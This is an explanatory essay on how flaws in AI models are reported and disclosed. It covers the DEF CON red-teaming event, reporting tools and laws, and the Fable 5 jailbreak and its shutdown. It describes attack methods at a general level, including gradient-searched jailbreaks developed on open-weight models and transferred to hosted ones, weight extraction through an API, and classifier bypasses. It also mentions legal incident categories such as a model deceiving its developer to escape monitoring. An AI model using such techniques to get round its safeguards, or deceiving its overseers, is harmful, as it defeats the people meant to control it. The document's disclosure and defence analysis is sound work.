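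The organisers had put the event together in three months, using four separate pieces of software. None of them let participants label each answer as harmful or harmless, so people had to explain their judgements in a text box. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could check these explanations against the data, and some did not match. The full record also stopped people from reporting only the failures. Harm was also difficult to judge because it could depend on the user's purpose or on local law, and some reports needed a legal expert.

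Personal help made a large difference. One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. His case suggests that many capable finders could write useful reports if someone showed them how. But the panel had a room full of helpers for two days, while a company with hundreds of millions of users can't coach each of them in person.

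### What researchers proposed

The next year, several of the people behind the DEF CON event were among the 34 authors who wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lagged far behind software security. It proposed a fuller system with a standard report, legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for flaws that affect several developers.

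Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say the standard report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw was a bad answer, the finder would also state how often it appeared, which would address the main weakness of the early DEF CON submissions.

Developers would accept reports of a broad range of safety flaws as well as security bugs, and would publish rules for testing. They would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken those rules. Longpre and Appel argue that this promise matters because many terms of service ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a cautious researcher might read these bans as covering ordinary safety tests.

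A disclosure coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, hosting services and app makers. Someone who found a flaw shared by several systems could then report it just once. The centre would also set the waiting period before publication and decide whether to extend it when asked. It would need very strong security, because attackers would want to steal its records of unfixed flaws.

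### What had changed by late 2026?

On 1 July 2026, Longpre and several co-authors released FLARE-AI, a working tool for filing the standard report. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. A finder can select several recipients for one report. Reporting to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). But at launch the tool was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and its creators hadn't yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

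FLARE-AI avoids some of the danger of collecting reports in one place by not storing them on its servers by default. The finder can download the report and decide who gets it.

Legal protection has also improved, though only where companies choose to offer it. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for good-faith AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers for authorised work, and to support them if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The US Justice Department had already said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's policy chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages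 self-harm may not count as a security researcher.

Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. Companies with fuller policies tend to include both, so mentioning AI probably didn't lead them to add the protection.

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is the nearest thing to a coordination centre for AI flaws. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a link between FLARE-AI and CERT/CC's existing platform. Staff there can review a report, look for the same weakness in other products, contact the affected companies and issue a CVE number. AI vulnerabilities can then be listed in the catalogue that software companies already watch. The link may help less with biased or flattering answers, because CVE is a catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

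Congress has considered a broader register. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop common definitions, severity measures and a national database of AI flaws. The bill's definition of a flaw closely follows that of Longpre and colleagues and doesn't require malicious intent or harm. The committee backed the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, but reporting would be voluntary, and the bill wouldn't require developers to fix a flaw or answer the person who found it.

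### Reports that led to a fix, and reports that didn't

One documented fix came from the DEF CON event. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card could be read as supporting that use, and the panel changed it during the event to rule out legal advice, about two months before McGregor and colleagues published their account. The fix was quick, but it changed only the documentation. It may protect a company that reads the card before building a legal chatbot, but OLMo would still have answered the same questions in the same way.

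A stronger example involves a hosted service. A team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that it could work out part of a commercial language model's weights from the answers its API returned. The team told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder before the team published in March 2024. It helped that the flaw threatened the companies' own property, that they could prove it existed, and that they could respond without retraining a model.

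In research first published in 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues found that a single change to a text, invisible to a human reader, could disrupt commercial language systems. They told several companies about the problem. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time. Shen and colleagues also got little response when they reported the jailbreaks they had collected.

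A few cases can't show how often disclosure succeeds. Researchers have a reason to write about being ignored, and a company that fixes a flaw quietly may leave no public record. But the successes and failures fit the pattern in the written policies. Companies responded best when the flaw hurt them directly and they had a simple way to respond.

### When should finders publish?

Some organisations that test AI now have different disclosure rules for different kinds of flaws. Transluce, a non-profit testing group, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Transluce will generally tell developers about a security vulnerability first, and won't normally wait more than 60 days to publish unless the developer is making a genuine effort and both sides agree to an extension. It may also tell other companies whose systems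 might share the vulnerability.

For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or poor responses to people in a mental health crisis, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would help the public. Treating these flaws differently is sensible because an early warning that a chatbot encourages delusions lets people choose another product and gives attackers almost nothing. Waiting 60 days for a fix that nobody knows how to make would only keep users from learning about the problem.

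Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is less clear for jailbreaks. It includes universal jailbreaks but also requires that a specific, feasible fix exists. A universal jailbreak that nobody can fix doesn't seem to qualify, although this kind would do the most damage if published early. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can patch the system, as with open-weight models.

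Transluce may also refuse to give advance notice to developers that don't offer researchers a safe harbour or that have a record of retaliating against them. These developers risk learning about their flaws only when the public does. This gives companies a reason to offer researchers legal protection even if no law requires it, but leaves their users exposed until they do.

Developers' own policies tend to give the developer more control. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or any third party without notice from the company, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But competitors are third parties, so if a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, a researcher who follows the rule strictly can't warn that company until Anthropic agrees.

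MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has gone further in limiting what it publishes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks. It reports how much each model's overall safety fell, but withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Trusted researchers and auditors can ask to see the full evidence under controlled conditions.

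Their main reasons are that nobody can recall a published jailbreak or patch every copy of an open-weight model, and that developers could train their models to pass a public test without making them generally safer. They also withhold each model's results for particular kinds of harm, such as weapons or child sexual exploitation, partly because their measurements aren't yet accurate enough. Child-safety experts told them that model-by-model results on exploitation would help organisations that fight it, and MLCommons expects to publish these once it can include proper margins of error.

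The restrictions make sense for working attacks, but they limit what outsiders can do with the results. A company choosing between two models can see which one weakens more under attack overall, but not which one is more likely to help someone build a weapon.

### What must developers report by law?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

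| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the public see it? | No, the public records law doesn't apply | No, but from 2028 the office must publish a yearly summary without names |

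The California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and the New York one from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A California report must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Another developer could not learn from these items how to check its own model for the same flaw.

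The laws also cover only the most serious events. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists several that count in New York, including a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would normally not count, even if it worked on every major model. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's sexualised images probably wouldn't either.

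In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and officials may share the reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law, as the legislature passed it, exempts these reports from public records requests and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. Secrecy is reasonable until a dangerous flaw is fixed, but the law sets no date for making reports public, so a flaw could stay confidential long after the developer has fixed it.

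## What did the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak show?

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. A report of the jailbreak reached the US government in June 2026, within days of the model's release. A day later the government used export controls to force the model offline, the first time the US had done this to a commercial AI model already in public use. Anthropic had a fix in place when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but the company and the government gave very different accounts of how dangerous the flaw had been.

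### From launch to suspension

Fable 5 belongs to a class of models that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic at first offered it only to selected companies, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could patch their software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon was one of the first 12 companies in the programme.

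On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that blocked dangerous hacking requests and, as a safety margin, many harmless requests that resembled them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one for longer agent tasks within days.

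| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about the bypass |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

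Accounts differ on how the report reached the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else. Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon engineers gave a report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. At least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice before officials knew, compared with the 90 days common in software.

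The order barred access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US or working at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed those powers for models that people use over the internet.

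### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

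A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. These accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic may have discussed the bypass at length without receiving the government's evidence, which Anthropic described that evening as only verbal.

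Ninety minutes was too short for a proper repair, since even Sangfor's highly automated classifier updates take at least 16 hours. Anthropic could perhaps have temporarily blocked every request about software security, or voluntarily suspended Fable 5 while it worked on a classifier. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. So the disagreement was over whether Fable 5 should stay online during the repair, which depended on how serious the flaw was.

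In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department when officials had first raised the problem, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If so, misuse began within three days of launch, well before the fix. But Semafor couldn't say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Without further evidence, we can't tell whether anyone exploited the flaw.

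### How dangerous was the bypass?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They got Fable 5 to help repair the code, then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that any useful model has to be able to do. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

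Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper added almost no risk, since anyone could have got them elsewhere, in one case from a model that nobody can withdraw. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. The paper used known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so its results can't show whether the bypass would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require trying the bypass on harder code and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the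 bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

The exploit code also gives officials a stronger case than Anthropic's first statement suggested. That statement mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic disclosed the exploit code later, in its account of 30 June. The code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris described, because the surest way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. An attacker could use the same script. Anthropic lists writing exploits among the things Fable 5 should block, so the safeguards failed at something they were meant to do, even if the failure didn't help anyone much.

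Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. SC Media (2026) reported that 126 people had signed an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asking the government to lift the controls. The signers argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They concluded that taking Fable 5 away would hurt defenders more than attackers.

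The number of signatures is weak evidence about the flaw because, according to Moussouris, the signatories she knew hadn't read the paper. The letter is better evidence of what security professionals think about restricting AI models in general. Some people in the field also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

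### A fix that sends users to a weaker model

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

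Other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so the fix did little to prevent people from getting the results in Amazon's paper. The fix's value depends on whether the bypass would also have worked on harder tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't.

The new classifier's drawback is clearer, since Anthropic acknowledged that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't publish the rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that defence consists of this routine work, and that organisations without access to Mythos 5 would now have to do more of it with a weaker model. She had predicted in June that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The later classifiers on Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer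 requests in early tests, which suggests that the drawback was at least partly temporary.

The research organisation FAR.AI also found the restored model hard to break. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the repair, so the result doesn't show how the original version would have done in June. 0DIN tested that version and found that 11 of its known jailbreaks worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8.

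The government had shut down one of the better-protected models. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That is consistent, since the danger of a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks as well as on how easily it works. But in Anthropic's tests, this bypass unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't do.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

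Much of the argument in June was about the word "serious", which had no agreed definition. Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. At the start of July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and scores them on four axes.

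| Axis | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities that existing tools don't, especially if it speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone with little skill at using language models can quickly turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique |

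The sum of the four scores determines the level, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, could be combined with other unfixed flaws, or would take a long time to fix.

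Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that attackers rushed to exploit in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as more severe because it would have given attackers something new. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it.

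By this standard, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's paper. Officials could reply that a score should reflect what a technique might unlock, which a few easy examples can't establish. The draft doesn't resolve this, and the companies that wrote it would benefit from low scores.

If severity is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak also counts as less severe whenever a competitor releases a similarly capable model. Commey's model of release decisions uses the same reasoning and is open to the same objection, that small additions by many companies can together be large.

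### Why publication raises the score

Discoverability alone can change a jailbreak's total score, because that axis is scored zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and the maximum when the technique is public. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a jailbreak scores 2 on each of the other three. The total would be 6 while the technique was confidential and 10 once someone posted it.

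Publicity can therefore raise or lower a jailbreak's severity score. A jailbreak gets a lower score if the software vulnerability it finds has become well known, as Log4Shell did, and a higher one if the jailbreak itself has. Both rules make sense, because publicity helps defenders fix a vulnerability but also helps attackers copy a jailbreak.

The second rule could give finders a reason to publish, though. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, so someone whose private report goes unanswered could get a faster response by posting the jailbreak. A confidential report also scores zero only because the assessor trusts that nobody else has the technique. The calls from at least five other companies are a reason for caution about that assumption. Officials haven't said what those companies had found, but CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies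 had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5.

CNAS proposed a different scale on 26 June, before Anthropic published its draft. It would rate a jailbreak's universality, its depth (whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task), the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it, which CNAS calls diffusion. Publishing a jailbreak would therefore raise its severity rating on this scale too. The larger difference is that the government would do the rating. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chooses a response. If officials had done that in June, they would have learned within days whether GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

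Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products. It recommends giving the scale to a neutral body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't impartial, but the concern is reasonable.

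He also warns against relying on a single number. Organisations spent years using CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, although a basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS scores. Similarly, the four axes of a jailbreak score don't cover what the targeted system can do. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

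In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This could spare people who find jailbreaks from dealing with a different scale at every company, but the industry would still be rating itself.

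### A partner found it, not the crowd

The case provides little support for the many-eyes argument. Fable 5 was open to the public when Amazon's researchers tested it, but those researchers were more like selected testers than Raymond's crowd of users. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had worked with a Mythos model since April. Its researchers also ran their tests on Mythos, which ordinary users couldn't do.

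Ordinary programmers may have come across the same behaviour in the three days Fable 5 was online, since the work resembled everyday code repair. They would have had little reason to report it, because a model that helped them fix their own programs would have seemed to be working properly. Only someone who knew what the safeguards were supposed to block would have seen a flaw, so having more users would not have helped much in recognising it.

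The finding supports letting expert partners attack the safeguards before launch more than it supports broad public access. If Amazon had found the bypass in May, Anthropic could have trained the classifier without taking anything away from users. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to support the testing.

The speed of the repair is also hard to generalise from. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier 19 days after the shutdown, and the classifier may have been ready sooner, since that period included negotiations in Washington. But the company was losing business on its best model while preparing to sell shares to the public, and few jailbreak reports create that much pressure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that such pressure also explains why Anthropic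 opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension but kept its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks closed, since the risks from those jailbreaks are no smaller.

Withdrawing Fable 5 was much faster than fixing the bypass. About a day after Jassy spoke to officials, nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5. This was possible only because Anthropic hosted the model. In the race model, withdrawal nearly eliminates the dangerous period, but it also stops every legitimate use. Defenders lost Fable 5 for 19 days and Mythos 5 for at least 14, while attackers could still use other models.

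### Will people still report jailbreaks?

People who report a flaw usually expect a fix, or at worst silence. Since June 2026, they also have to consider that they and their colleagues might lose a tool they rely on as a result. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that staff were joking that their company had "snitched", and others were sorry they had never got to use Fable 5.

Developers have a similar problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic has promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, but a company that fears a 90-minute deadline has a reason to interpret "significant" narrowly. Competitors now have a reason to report the flaws they find to the government first.

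The threat of a shutdown could also improve reporting, by making it riskier for a developer to ignore a credible report. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened the cyber-jailbreak programme on HackerOne at the same time. Nobody has published figures on whether companies have received more or fewer reports since June, so we can't tell which effect is stronger.

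Much of the deterrent to reporting flaws is uncertainty about the consequences. The government hadn't published a standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, so neither Amazon nor Anthropic could have predicted what the report would lead to. If officials committed to a threshold, such as considering a shutdown only for jailbreaks that an independent tester had rated high or critical, people could report minor flaws without worrying that millions of users might lose access to a model.

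## Do open weights help defenders?

After Amazon reported the Fable 5 bypass, everyone lost access to the model for 19 days. Researchers can't lose an open-weight model this way, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. They can also run experiments that aren't possible through a chat website, and some of this work has probably helped protect hosted models. But few users seem to look inside the models they download, and attackers get the same access.

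### What the weights make possible

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of auditing a model only by sending requests and reading its answers. Auditors have to guess which requests will reveal a problem, and they can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer.

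Someone with a model's weights can read its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a request. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only send requests has to look for signs of pandering in the answers. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor with the activations could train a small classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier failed, the model probably wouldn't have the information it needed to pander. That would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless answers.

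The weights also let a tester compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would alter the answer. A program can follow the gradients towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of trying changes at random. The resulting input often looks like nonsense, so a human tester would be very unlikely to type it. Testers can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has the knowledge to answer a dangerous request that it refuses.

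A private copy has two other advantages. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that once a company retires a version of a hosted model, nobody can repeat the experiments done on it. A downloaded model stays the same, so other people can check a finding years later. Its developer also can't stop an unwelcome test by suspending the tester's account.

Testing from the outside is still necessary when a model's weights are open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, partly because it shows how a system behaves in practice. A downloaded model lacks the filters and account checks that a company adds to its own service, so studying the weights can't establish how safe that service is.

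### How many people look inside?

Lee and colleagues' study of r/LocalLLaMA offers some clues, although they didn't set out to measure inspection. They list 79 popular posts about building and adapting open models. Most are about running models efficiently, compressing them to fit on a home computer, fine-tuning them or connecting them to documents. Two are about malicious model files, and none of the titles mentions studying a model's activations or looking for holes in its safeguards. The researchers also sorted members' remarks about openness and their reasons for using open models. They counted 219 about building tools and 46 about experimenting and learning, but only four about transparency.

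Members do find faults. One post reported a bug in converting Llama 3 to a popular file format, and another said that compression seemed to harm the same model unusually badly. Commenters also often challenged flattering test results. This resembles Raymond's account of Linux, but many of the faults were in the software around the models or in altered copies of them.

Lee and colleagues chose topics to suit their own questions and then took the posts with the most comments, so they could easily have missed a few threads about safety. People who study models' internals may also publish elsewhere. Miller and colleagues looked at academic papers, mostly the most-cited ones, that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 uses that required the weights. About two-thirds involved fine-tuning, and 27%, or around 70, involved examining the model's internals. In a comparison sample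 of 137 uses of closed models, researchers almost always just sent requests and read the answers.

Miller and colleagues left out papers that only sent requests to open models, so the 27% isn't a share of all research on those models. It is even further from the share of all users. Nobody has measured that share, but the two studies suggest it is small. This doesn't refute the many-eyes argument, because a few dozen skilled people can find many flaws. But it does mean that a model's download count is a poor guide to how closely anyone has examined it, as was true of OpenSSL before Heartbleed.

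### Which findings became defences?

The clearest case involves the files that models come in. Many developers share models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file, so an attacker can hide malware in a model. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, now displays warnings from security companies that scan uploads, and developers can use a safer format called SafeTensors. One of those companies had scanned 1.4 million collections of model files by April 2025, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

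The finding almost certainly led to the defence here, because the scans exist to catch files like these. But this was an ordinary software flaw, and nobody had to understand a model's weights to find it. Researchers have also shown that well-hidden code can get past scanners.

Probes are a better test of whether research on weights helps. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect that a request is about hacking. Casper and colleagues listed probes in 2024 among the tools that require internal access, and noted that most academic evaluation had used openly available models. Anthropic has since deployed probes in the final classifier design that Cunningham and colleagues described. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports Google's work on probes that detect hacking requests to its hosted model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes need little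 extra computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway, which helps explain why Anthropic's final design took so much less computation to run than its old one.

The link to open models is plausible but unproven. Public research came first and probably saved both companies time. But the companies can read the activations of their own models, so they might have developed the same defence without open-weight models.

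Developers of hosted models have also received direct warnings from attacks on open models. For example, Gray Swan shared attacks on open-weight models with companies after its second contest. The companies haven't said publicly whether they used these attacks to retrain any models.

### Attacks that carry over

Casper and colleagues reported that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the hosted ones. Those hosted models are now old, and companies have since added classifiers that an attacker can't download and study. Attacks developed on one model also don't always work on another, as those Gray Swan published for Qwen showed.

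Even a low rate of transfer is useful to an attacker. Someone who makes thousands of failed attempts on a hosted model may lose the account, but nobody sees attempts on a private copy. Suppose that only 5% of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the hosted model. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 20 of them on the hosted model has about a 64% chance that at least one works, while sending only 20 suspicious requests.

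Developers of hosted models gain less from the technique itself because their staff can already compute gradients on their own models. An open model mainly gives new methods to outsiders. The developer benefits only if those outsiders report what they find and the fix works, whereas an attacker can use a successful attack immediately.

One more release may still add little risk, because attackers already have many open-weight models to practise on. The added risk is probably greatest when a company publishes a model closely related to one it hosts, since the two are more likely to share weaknesses.

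### Flagged models that stay in use

Finding a flaw in an open-weight model helps its users only if they hear about it and act. Nguyen and colleagues tested this for 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had publicly flagged. They searched for the models' names in public GitHub code and in other places where developers reuse models.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent of reuse |
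|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 GitHub projects. Others have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to the safer SafeTensors format.

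A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the name that appeared most often belongs to a tiny model made for software tests. The scanner can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined how some of the programs loaded the models. The program was exposed in 553 of the 554 places where the loading method mattered for the particular flaw. In 272 cases the programmer had used a function with no safeguard against unsafe files, and in 261 had left out or switched off an available safeguard.

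These figures don't show that developers read the warnings and ignored them. The study doesn't compare the date of each warning with the date of the code, and many programmers may never have seen a warning, because they appear on the model's page and not in the tools programmers use. Users of ordinary software packages can get automatic alerts about known vulnerabilities in their own projects. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, and the recurring code patterns they extracted included no checks of where a model had come from or whether its file was genuine.

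Part of this problem is simple to fix, because many programming frameworks download models through the same few functions. A warning or a block there would reach many projects at once. But the flags mostly concern what happens when a computer loads or runs a file. Scanners can't yet produce a similar list of models that give dangerous advice or obey hidden instructions, so warnings about those flaws probably reach even fewer users.

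### Do later models benefit?

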